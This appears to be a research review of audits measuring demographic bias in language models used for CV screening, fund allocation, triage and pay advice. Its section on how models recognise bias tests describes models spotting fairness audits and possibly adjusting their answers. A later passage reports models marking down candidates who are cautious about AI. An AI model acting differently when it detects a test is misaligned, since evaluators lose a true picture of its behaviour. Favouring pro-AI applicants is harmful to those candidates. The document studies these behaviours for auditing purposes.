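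The rule's official standing has weakened. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In August, experts quoted in Maurer's *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) advised employers to keep checking for adverse impact. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the rule, although liability for disparate impact remains.

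### How often does a model disagree with itself?

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a flip rate of 10% does not necessarily mean that the name decided the outcome for one applicant in ten. Suppose the auditor runs the A-version of every application twice, changing nothing, and 9% of the decisions change. With this noise floor, about 90 of the 100 flips in the example would be expected without any change of name. The remaining percentage point is within the sampling error, which is roughly two points either way for 1,000 pairs, so the flip rate would no longer be evidence of discrimination. The split of 60 to 40 would still count for as much as before, because random flips should favour A and B equally often.

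A model can decide the same case differently from one run to the next, and a floor of 9% for such differences is realistic. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each through a medical agent, a system that works through a case in several steps. With the main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of the paired decisions differed between identical runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither a model's size nor its developer explained the order. Most of the differences came from borderline cases. The main model decided 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision the same way every time.

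Auditors can also go wrong in the other direction and conclude that a model is fair because its flip rate is no higher than its noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed why this doesn't follow. If a model says yes to a case with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If the probability is p for the A-version and q for the B-version, then:

expected flip rate = average of the two noise floors + (p − q)²

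Suppose a model advances a borderline applicant 60% of the time under name A and 50% of the time under name B, a serious disadvantage for B. Running the same version twice would produce different decisions 48% of the time for A and 50% for B. The expected flip rate between A and B is the average of these two floors, 49%, plus the squared difference in advancement rates, which adds only one point. The result is 50%, exactly what the auditor would see by running the B-version twice. The direction of the flips does reveal the disadvantage, because in 100 such pairs about 30 would favour A and 20 would favour B. However, a test of direction can miss discrimination if a model favours women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs, because the two effects can cancel out.

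Setting the temperature to zero reduces the noise but may not remove it. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, three of four models running on a local computer stopped giving conflicting answers, while a model on a commercial server still gave them in 2.3% of comparisons. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that 0.7% to 2.7% of items in a test of software use ever changed between runs at temperature zero. Rewording the prompts without changing their meaning made a larger difference. Taking a majority vote over five runs cut the main medical model's noise floor by 39%, but an auditor who does this tests a voting system that the hospital may not use.

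Few audits have reported a floor so far. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports one, along with the smallest effect the study could have detected. It also uses two names per group to help separate the effect of the group from the effect of a single name.

### FairFund-Bench: one set of models, several verdicts

Audits of the same model have often contradicted each other. Some audits of GPT-3.5 found that women and ethnic minorities did better than equally qualified White men, and others found that they did worse. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, tested whether the audit's format could explain this. He wrote 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, modelled on nearly 1.3 million real campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe. He then combined each appeal with names signalling four racial groups and two genders, which gave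 600 requests.

Fourteen models from seven providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, and divided $10,000 among several people. The prompts with several appeals came in two forms. In a transparent test, the appeals were identical except for one feature, such as the racial signal in the name. In a disguised test, the appeals also described different situations, so that no single prompt looked like a test. To estimate the effect of race in the disguised test, Lukk rotated the names across prompts so that every group appeared with every situation equally often.

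| Task | Difference between groups |
|---|---|
| Rating one appeal at a time | Compared with White claimants, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher, Hispanic claimants 0.06 and Asian claimants 0.05 |
| Ranking appeals side by side | Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions below White claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 below, which could be chance. No effect for Black claimants |
| Dividing $10,000, transparent test | Average gap of $36 by race and $25 by gender |
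| Dividing $10,000, disguised test | Average gap of $121 by race and $102 by gender |

Minorities have a small advantage when bias is measured by ratings, but some of them have a small disadvantage when it is measured by rankings. In the transparent tests of race and gender, the median model always split the money equally. Grok 4.20 was the main exception and did so in only about a third of the tests involving race. In the disguised tests, the median model split the money equally in 2% of prompts for race and 28% for gender.

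Some of the rise in the dollar gap from $36 to $121 could be chance. The gaps are averages of absolute differences, which cannot be negative and so do not cancel out, and the amounts naturally vary more when the appeals describe different situations. A comparison using names from a single group would show how much of the rise is chance.

The reason a person needed help affected the amount far more than the person's name. People who needed help because of an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people whose own choice had led to the need. This second group received $691 more than people with a stigmatised cause, such as losing a job through drinking. Claimants with a stigmatised cause received $795 more if they mentioned a step towards recovery, such as starting treatment. These differences had the same direction across models and tasks. They match how people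 in Western countries tend to judge welfare claimants, but that does not make them fair. If a stigmatised cause of need is more common in one group, a model that penalises it can disadvantage that group even if names don't affect its decisions.

Lukk did not ask people to divide the money in the same cases, so the study cannot show whether the models were more or less biased than human judges.

### Does the reversal appear in hiring, lending and triage?

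Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and emergency triage, where regulators watch decisions more closely. They used 12 profiles for each area and combined every profile with 40 names. They sent 40,726 requests to three closed models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5) and two whose weights anyone can download (Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3). The models rated single profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four profiles at a time, with ties allowed.

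Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the reversal. They had planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants) in three areas and three formats. At the 5% level, nearly two of the 36 would look significant by chance even if names had no effect. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none remained significant. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with White names, about half the difference Lukk found. Their callback rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, compared with a base rate of 56%.

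A result of "no significant difference" means little if the test is too weak to find one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial penalties to the triage rankings. They measured a penalty of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish penalties of 0.10 or less from zero, and the disputed effect is only 0.067 positions. After seeing their first results, they therefore added 3,000 ranking prompts in hiring, which let them rule out a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052 positions there. They could not rule out a penalty of the disputed size in the lending and triage rankings.

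The order of the applications had at least as much influence as the names. Being listed first moved an application up by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest effect of race or gender was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between these two effects is uncertain. Because each group appeared in each position equally often, the order did not distort the comparison between groups. It can distort the comparison when a recruiter pastes in a list only once, sorted by surname.

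Vohra and Ravikiran made a mistake in one of their own checks that shows how easily an audit can produce a false result. When they reworded the instructions, one version seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. But in this smaller test, the Black names happened to appear on weaker applications. Once they compared the same applications, the effect was 0.01 points and could easily be chance.

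When they ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models, both effects went in the same direction as in his study, but neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The reversal may therefore depend on something in the charity appeals. It may also depend on the ranking rules, because Lukk's models had to put the claimants in strict order. Unless ties are allowed, a model must rank one claimant above another even when their cases are identical.

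The two studies together make a good case that names alone have small effects on recent models in short, standardised tasks. They also show that effects this small can change direction or vanish when the task changes, so an audit in one format cannot support a general verdict on a model. It remains unclear whether side-by-side ranking generally turns an advantage into a penalty. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that 12 profiles per area and five models are a narrow base, and that they mostly switched off the models' reasoning, which many employers would leave on.

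### How models recognise a bias test

Recruiters rarely receive four applications that are identical except for the names, but such sets are common in bias research and probably in the text that models learn from. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the earlier prompts in a new session and asked what each request had been for. In open-ended answers, the models described 89% of the transparent tests as fairness or bias tests, compared with 2% of the disguised tests and none of the prompts with a single application.

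The wording of this question mattered too. When the models chose from a list that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", they picked that option for 70% of the disguised tests, but also for 74% of placebo prompts in which all the names came from one group, so the list had probably suggested the answer. A model that identifies a test when asked afterwards may also not have taken this into account when it made the decision.

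Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits in transparent tests: the models may detect the audit and adjust their behaviour, they may repeat what they learned from similar tests in training, or they may be right to treat equal cases equally. He considers the behaviour specific to race and gender, because the same models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of need. Vohra and Ravikiran's results count against that view. Their models also tied every set of applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described these sets as bias tests just as often. Unlike most hobbies, a cause of need gives a model a reason to distinguish between people.

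Whichever explanation is right, auditors learn little about how a model treats a set of different applications by showing it identical ones together. They can reduce this problem by giving the model one application at a time or by varying the content, much as Bertrand and Mullainathan varied the fonts, layouts and cover letters of their CVs.

### Why different cues give different answers

FairFund-Bench and the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran use only names to signal race and gender. Lukk cites recent work in which different cues for the same group led to contradictory conclusions about the same model. In Hofmann's experiments, for example, mentioning a group directly gave opposite results to using its dialect.

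One reason is that a model may miss a weak cue. Gaebler and colleagues checked for this, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not, so some of the small effects Vohra and Ravikiran found could come from names that the models did not associate with any group. Cues also carry other information, since a name can suggest social class as well as race, and a dialect can suggest education or how formal the writer meant to be. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared callbacks for each first name with the education of mothers who chose it and found little connection, which makes class an unlikely explanation for the racial gap in callbacks. Audits of models seldom include such a check. Finally, an explicit label is the cue most likely to trigger what a model learned in post-training about treating groups equally.

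An auditor should therefore test with the cues that will appear in the system's inputs in practice. For a tool that reads CVs without names, this means using other signals, such as clubs and schools. For a chatbot that advises patients, writing style probably matters more than a name, which the patient may never type.

### Stereotype benchmarks and system cards

Many developers use a quicker kind of test. BBQ, a benchmark that Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, consists of short scenes, each with a multiple-choice question. For example, a scene might involve an older and a younger man in a phone shop, and the question might be which of them was bad with technology. If the scene doesn't include that information, the right answer is that one cannot know. A second version adds the missing fact, to test whether the model follows the text or the stereotype. OpenAI and Anthropic have both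 reported BBQ results in system cards, the documents they publish about the testing of a new model.

A good BBQ score shows that a model avoids stereotyped guesses in this format, but it is weak evidence about the model's decisions. Lukk classes BBQ among the tests of how models portray groups, while an employer needs to know how a model distributes interviews. In BBQ's ambiguous scenes, the model succeeds by declining to choose, but a screening tool has to score every applicant. The scenes also name the groups openly, which is where post-training tends to work best. Finally, the format is well known, so a model may have learned how to answer it.

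In Jia and colleagues' study, word-association scores predicted decisions poorly, and BBQ scores may do no better. A hospital or employer that relies on the BBQ score in a system card assumes that the score is related to the model's decisions. It could test this assumption directly by running a counterfactual audit with its own prompt and the kind of cases it handles.

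## Do language models screen job applicants unequally?

Audits of CV screening have found models that favour White applicants, models that favour Black applicants and models that treat both alike. The results vary partly because the models of 2023 differ from those of 2026, and partly because the audits use different tasks. The same model can favour one group when it scores CVs and another when it answers yes or no.

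### Matching CVs to job advertisements

Screening software can select CVs without generating text, by using an embedding model to turn each document into a long list of numbers and choosing the CVs whose numbers are most similar to those of the job advertisement. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models based on Mistral 7B, an open language model. They added names to 554 public CVs, compared them with 571 job advertisements in nine occupations, and checked whose CVs ranked in the top 10% for each advertisement.

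White-associated names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Male names did better in 51.9% and female names in 11.1%. Black men fared worst, since the models favored White men over them in every test. Each test covered one model and one occupation, so these percentages measure how consistent the preference was, not how many applicants would lose an interview because of it.

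The result depended on the choice of names, however. To mirror the US population, Wilson and Caliskan had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large text collection as the Black names. When they used equally common names, the models preferred the Black names in 51.9% of the tests and the White names in 22.2%. The models may therefore have favoured common names rather than White names as such, which would still put Black applicants with rare names at a disadvantage.

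### Scores from the models of 2023 and 2024

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked text-generating models to score about 361,000 fictitious CVs from 0 to 100. They randomly assigned each CV's experience, education and skills. In their summary for VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), the researchers report that all five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) gave women higher scores than men, and most gave Black men lower scores than White men.

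GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than White men, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Comparing applicants only by race would mostly hide the penalty for Black men. With groups of equal size, the gap between Black and White applicants is 0.07 points, because Black women's high scores offset Black men's low scores. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of applicants, Black men's chances of advancing would be 1.4 percentage points lower than White men's, and Black women's would be 1.7 higher.

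Results were more uniform for the Texas teaching applications. In the final version of that audit, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues' *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. The audit covered 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias in large language models*.

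The pattern in GPT-3.5 also persisted when Gaebler and colleagues removed the interview transcripts, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The last result suggests that the model was probably not just matching teachers to the pupils they would teach.

### Fourteen models and one yes-or-no question

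Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the United States. The profiles in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, and differed only in name, with one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. A fixed prompt told each model to act as a hiring manager and to say "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. A second test, with results for 13 of the models, compared men and women using 48,048 pairs of profiles.

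The table shows gaps in percentage points. A positive gap favours White names or men, and a negative gap favours Black names or women. A dagger marks gaps that could be due to chance after a correction for the number of models.

| Model | Share of "yes" answers in the race test | Race gap | Sex gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 † | −5.80 |
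| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 † | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 † | −0.03 † |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 † | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 † | no result |
| Qwen3.5 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | −0.14 † | +0.11 † |
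| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 † |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5 was the only model from 2023 and the only one that significantly favoured White names or men. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 percentage points that Kline, Rose and Walters found in a field experiment at 108 large US employers. GPT-3.5 accepted nearly everyone, but it rejected roughly 10% of applicants with Black names and 8% of those with White names.

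Gao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's models first favoured White names, then Black names, and then neither, as correction methods matured. Other developers' models fit this pattern less closely. GLM-5.1, the newest model tested, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names. The small Llama 3.1 8B had the largest, while the bigger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, had almost no gap.

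The design has several limits. Gao and colleagues used one prompt, accepted only yes-or-no answers, and switched off reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The postings gave the company, job title, place and date but no requirements, so the models had little to judge the applicants against. GPT-oss-120b also advanced 13% of applicants in the race test but 45% in the sex test, with the same prompt. Gao and colleagues do not explain this difference, which is far larger than any effect of names.

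Prompts without realistic context may also understate the gaps. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which adding such context produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates. Reasoning could narrow the gaps. In an exploratory test by Vohra and Ravikiran, turning it on further reduced the slight advantage of Black names in hiring scores.

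### The newest models

In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (November 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol. The models judged 572 CVs against seven criteria, and the researchers combined these judgments into a score from 0 to 100. They then added one line to each CV, either a name or an explicit statement of sex, ethnicity or origin. Neither model's scores changed significantly with the group that the line indicated.

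Chance had a much larger effect. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the unchanged CVs seven times and used the average scores to draw up a reference shortlist of five for each job. In a typical run, about 30% of the applicants on Luna's reference shortlists and 18% of those on Sol's missed the top five. Whether an applicant near the cut-off is shortlisted therefore depends heavily on which run the employer uses. With this much noise, the test could also have missed a small bias.

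The same study included JEV, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to preset answers instead of writing text. Only 2.9% of its shortlist places changed between runs, so the study could detect much smaller effects. Black names scored 0.24 points higher than White names, and Asian names scored 0.11 points lower. The largest difference was between applicants who stated an African origin and those who stated a North American one, with the former scoring 0.37 points higher. These differences are tiny on a scale of 100, and each group had only two names, so some may come from the particular names.

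Other recent audits also found little bias. The review *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes a study by Pavlopoulos with 30,384 evaluations in which race and sex had almost no effect, apart from small gaps for some combinations of model and context. Vohra and Ravikiran likewise reported null results for hiring, lending and triage. The evidence that names alone produce large gaps in current models is therefore weak.

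### Caste, ethnicity and the form of the question

Most hiring audits use American names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, also tested surnames from India, where the constitution protects groups known as Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. They gave 14 job descriptions and matching CVs to four open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Overall, they found no significant link between surname category and the models' scores or shortlisting decisions.

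Individual scores could still differ sharply. DeepSeek gave the same weakened CV for an orthopaedic surgeon 30 under the name Rahul Damor, whose surname belongs to the protected category, and 70 under the name Rahul Tiwari. The original CV had scored 72 under both names. In another case, Nemotron gave the applicant with a protected surname 78 and the other 55. Roy and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so the differences may be little more than noise and don't show that a model disfavours a caste.

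Although the models showed no overall gap, they still portrayed castes unequally. When Roy and colleagues asked them to invent names for people in various occupations, between 7.6% and 11.3% of the surnames came from the protected groups, which make up about 29% of India's population. An employer who used such names in training material would underrepresent these groups, even if the same model scored their CVs fairly.

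A parallel test used 400 first names typical of White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people in the United States. All 29 significant differences came from Nemotron, one of the four models tested. Its median score for the surgeon's CV, for example, was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. An employer who uses only one model can therefore learn little from an average across models.

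Roy and colleagues also compared scores out of 100 with yes-or-no decisions. When they removed three required qualifications from a CV, its scores fell in at least 13 of the 14 jobs for every model. Yes-or-no decisions changed much less. Nemotron shortlisted the weaker CV less often in only two jobs, and GPT-OSS in 11. If missing qualifications barely change a model's yes-or-no answers, a name may barely change them either, so a small gap in those answers doesn't guarantee a small gap in scores.

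When the models compared two CVs, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time when it came first. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026) found the opposite tendency in most of 20 models, and the first-listed person won 57.2% of the comparisons. An employer therefore cannot assume that one model's order effect applies to another.

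### Did developers correct the bias or overcorrect it?

Several research teams suspect that post-training contributes to these gaps. Developers may have trained their models to avoid discrimination against women and minorities, and some of this training may have overcorrected. On this view, the training succeeded in GPT-5.4 mini, which showed neutral results, but went too far in Llama 3.1 8B, which showed a gap. Gaebler and colleagues, as well as An and colleagues, propose overcorrection as a possible cause of the gaps they found, but neither team tested it.

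Gao and colleagues add that models which favour Black names also tend to favour women, which they see as consistent with a common cause in post-training. This pattern depends on one model, GPT-3.5. Across the 13 models with both results in their table, the correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.31, but it falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so the two gaps are practically unrelated among the later models.

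*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing ten open models before and after post-training. The models chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, and the researchers varied the race, sex and age of one applicant. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten shifted in this direction. In OLMo 3, the bias arose during training on sample answers, the stage that also most improved the model's ability to recognise well-matched applicants.

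Post-training can therefore create a bias against a group that already faces discrimination. A plausible explanation is that developers mainly correct the biases they test for and focus more on race and sex than on age. The study does not show this, because it did not examine what the developers were trying to correct.

Test recognition is a less convincing explanation. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested did not identify prompts with a single application as bias tests, and the studies by An, Gaebler and Gao all presented one application at a time. A model that recognised the test would also be expected to treat applicants equally, which could produce a null result but not a preference for Black names.

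Differences in study design explain more than model generation does, and GPT-3.5 is the clearest case. It favoured men and White names when Gao and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers, women when it scored CVs for An and colleagues, and both women and minorities when it rated teachers for Gaebler and colleagues. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* mentions two more audits of CV screening that used the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy and political affiliation. The 2023 model thus already favoured women or minorities in some tasks, a supposedly newer pattern, so it is hard to establish a general reversal between generations from its yes-or-no answers alone.

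GPT-4o mini advanced women more often than men in Gao's test, but estimated salaries $899 higher for men when Keita and colleagues gave it 2,484 CVs in male and female versions. The versions also differed in wording, for instance describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". In a smaller test of four models with identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimates of three models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but of only one when they played a senior expert.

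The job advertisement can affect the direction of a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models and found that advertisements stressing assertive, independent behaviour lowered female candidates' scores, while wording about cooperation partly reversed the effect. Explicit labels for the candidates' identity caused most of the bias, so the effect may be weaker for CVs that contain only a name. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, reviews evidence that models often score women higher, but that the direction of the bias may depend on the language of the advertisement.

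Gao's comparison is good evidence that newer models rarely penalise Black names in a short yes-or-no task. It doesn't rule out a penalty for Black men, because it reports race and sex separately and an advantage for Black women could hide it. It also doesn't cover cues other than names, such as dialect. The models Hofmann tested gave speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs even when race wasn't mentioned, and a model could easily favour a Black name and still mark down the dialect.

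### Age, disability and overlapping characteristics

These audits mostly examine race and sex, although employers discriminate on other grounds too. Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of field experiments in which discrimination against older and disabled applicants was at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity. There is much less evidence on how language models treat these groups.

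In the best-known disability study, Glazko and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2024 by adding a disability-related award to a CV. Such an award ought to help an applicant if it has any effect, but according to Wilson and Caliskan, the model ranked the CV with the award highest in only 25% of cases. Keita and colleagues note that instructions to be fair reduced this bias. GPT-4 is an old model, and it is unclear whether the models of late 2026 have the same bias.

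Age bias could become more serious if many employers use similar models. When people make the decisions, an applicant whom one firm rejects out of prejudice may do better at the next. Bone and colleagues found that the share of applicants consistently rejected across their ten models rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after it. Part of the rise is defensible, since the post-trained models agreed more often about skills and fields of study. But the share also ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, mainly because of age discrimination.

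These figures come from open models that are small enough to run on a single graphics processor and that chose between only two applicants at a time. Real employers also add their own criteria, which would make their decisions less alike. The risk is still a good reason to test several models on the same applicants, because auditing one model cannot show whether others would reject the same people.

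Overlapping characteristics, such as race and sex, can change the direction of a bias as well as its size. In An's data, being Black lowered a man's score from GPT-3.5 but raised a woman's. An audit should therefore report each combination of race and sex separately, which requires more test cases because each group is smaller. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found that penalties and rewards also depended on the job, and that several apparently neutral models were poor at judging whether a CV matched the job.

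### Is a gap in favour of a disadvantaged group discrimination?

Gao and colleagues hold that a screener that systematically favours any group does not treat applicants equally. Knowledge at Wharton likewise warns against treating the higher ratings of women and minorities as a fix for unfairness. This position judges fairness by how each individual is treated. If a model rejects a man because of his name, he loses an interview for a reason unrelated to the job, and discrimination by other employers against other people does not make his rejection fairer.

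The opposing view starts from the group and holds, as Rozado describes it, that fairness sometimes requires different treatment to correct for social inequalities. Wilson and Caliskan make a related criticism of technical fixes that aim only at sameness between groups. Citing Drage and Mackereth, they argue that a remedy has to address the imbalances of power behind hiring. Screening is only the first stage of hiring. If interviewers still favour White applicants, a neutral model will feed into a biased process, and a small advantage for other applicants at screening could offset some of the disadvantage they face later.

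The measured gaps fit the argument for compensation badly, although the argument is a serious one. Compensation requires deciding whom to help and by how much, and no employer made that decision here. The advantage for Black names ranged from almost nothing to three points, depending on the model. In An's experiment, GPT-3.5 favoured White women and disadvantaged Black men, who also face discrimination from human employers. Even someone who accepts compensation in principle has little reason to leave it to an accident of training.

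The direction of the bias also depends on whether the outcome is welcome. In Rozado's experiment, the models chose women in 56.4% of decisions about benefits such as promotions, university places and loans. They chose men in 51.3% of decisions about unwelcome outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, which is close to parity. Differences by ethnicity were very small for benefits and not significant for unwelcome outcomes. The models were choosing between two people across many areas of life, so the figures do not directly show how they would screen CVs.

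### What is missing: products in use

Nearly all of this evidence comes from researchers who wrote their own prompts for general-purpose models. Employers often buy finished software, which may add filters, company criteria or a second model. In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan knew of no external audit of AI screening tools for racial or gender bias, mainly because vendors keep their systems closed. They mention one audit, done with a vendor's cooperation, that found no adverse impact, but its assumptions make the result hard to generalise.

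The JEV study comes closer to testing a product in use, because it tested a commercial model, but Ul Haq and colleagues supplied the scoring rules and used public CVs instead of an employer's real applicants. Independent evidence on Workday's screening software in use would be especially valuable, because the software is the subject of a US class action over alleged discrimination by race, sex and age. A useful audit would run the employer's own configuration on realistic applications, repeat each case, and compare the shortlists as well as the scores.

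## What other personnel decisions are affected?

Swapping the names on a CV shows whether a screening tool treats groups alike, but not whether it picks good candidates. Some tools pick candidates badly. Language models also influence pay, appraisals and interview scores, and many applicants now use them to write their applications.

### Do screening tools recognise the better candidate?

A screener's accuracy is hard to check because nobody knows which of two real applicants would have done the job better. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs of CVs in which one candidate is clearly stronger. The researchers took 186 real job advertisements and had Claude and Gemini write CVs with exactly the required qualifications. They then removed one to three of those qualifications, or added one to three that the employer preferred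 but did not require. Nine models compared the two CVs in each pair and could decline to choose.

The table shows how often seven of the nine models chose the stronger candidate. Where there is a range, the lower figure is for CVs written by Claude and the higher one for those written by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
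| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |

Llama 3.3 70B chose the stronger candidate in no more than 50% of the closest pairs, the rate expected from guessing, because it often declined to choose. Declining was the most common error for eight of the nine models. It does less harm than picking the weaker candidate, provided that a recruiter then looks at both CVs. The small Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in 65% of its errors.

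Real applicants rarely differ so neatly, and accuracy fell by nine points on average when Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real CVs. But larger and newer models generally did better, and all nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may make fewer mistakes.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* tested the free versions of eight chatbot platforms in 2025 with a cruder task. It gave each model three CVs without names and asked it to score each one out of 100 for the matching job and for two unrelated jobs. For a job in human resources, ChatGPT's fast version gave 83 to the human resources CV, 61 to one from a bank's call centre and 24 to one from finance. Grok's fast version gave the same CVs 92, 92 and 89.

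The audit then submitted two CVs from waiters and baristas for a finance director post. One was honest, while the other was full of financial jargon, including a claim to have overheard conversations about working capital. The jargon almost entirely determined the scores from the fast version of Grok and the slow version of Mistral's chatbot Le Chat. The fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini scored both CVs very low.

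The audit used only three CVs, and it relied on ChatGPT to confirm how well qualified the candidates were, which may have favoured ChatGPT. Still, the Grok result shows why a clean bias audit can mislead. Suppose a tool gives all 200 applicants a score of about 90. Changing an applicant's name doesn't change the score, so the tool passes. The employer must still choose ten people to interview, and ends up choosing by tiny random differences in score or by who applied first, so qualified people of every group lose interviews for no good reason. If the tool counts keywords, it also favours people who know the right jargon, who may not be spread evenly across groups. The employer could hardly justify any resulting disadvantage to a group by the needs of the job, because the tool doesn't measure ability to do it.

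Candidates' irrelevant opinions can also influence the result. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (Mao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 CVs so that the same candidate trusted AI, was cautious about it, used it without comment or did not mention it. All seven models preferred the version that did not mention AI to the cautious one, by margins of 6 to 62 percentage points. The cautious version only stressed checking AI output and keeping people in charge, which many employers would consider a strength. The effect was small compared with that of differences in qualifications, so it would matter mostly between similarly qualified candidates.

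### Generated CVs, pay and appraisals

When a model writes a document about a person, it may fill in missing details with stereotypes. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. The study also tested ChatGPT for this bias by having it write CVs for 54 occupations under 16 female and 16 male names, almost 17,300 for each sex, according to Science News' *Biased online images train AI bots to see women as younger*. The women in the CVs were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had less work experience, as Walsh reports for the University of California.

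ChatGPT then scored the CVs from 1 to 100 and gave the women's CVs lower scores. This could simply reflect the shorter careers it had invented for the women, in which case the harm arose when it wrote the CVs and carried over into the scores. Stanford University (2025) also reports that older men received higher ratings even when the CVs started from the same information. Real applicants usually supply their own work history, which leaves ChatGPT less to invent. The risk is greatest for someone who enters a name and a job title and edits the result lightly.

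A survey by the company Resume Builder, cited in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, found that half of managers use AI to help with decisions such as promotions, raises and dismissals. If a manager enters three brief notes and asks for a full-page appraisal, the model has to invent most of the wording, and it may describe a man and a woman differently. This is an inference from the CV experiment, which did not test appraisals.

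The measured gaps in salary advice are small but can add up. The gap between women and men in GPT-4o mini's estimates, mentioned earlier, was $899. If a woman accepted a starting salary that much lower than a man's and both salaries rose by 3% a year, she would earn about $10,300 less over ten years. However, advice does not set pay directly, and many employers have fixed pay scales.

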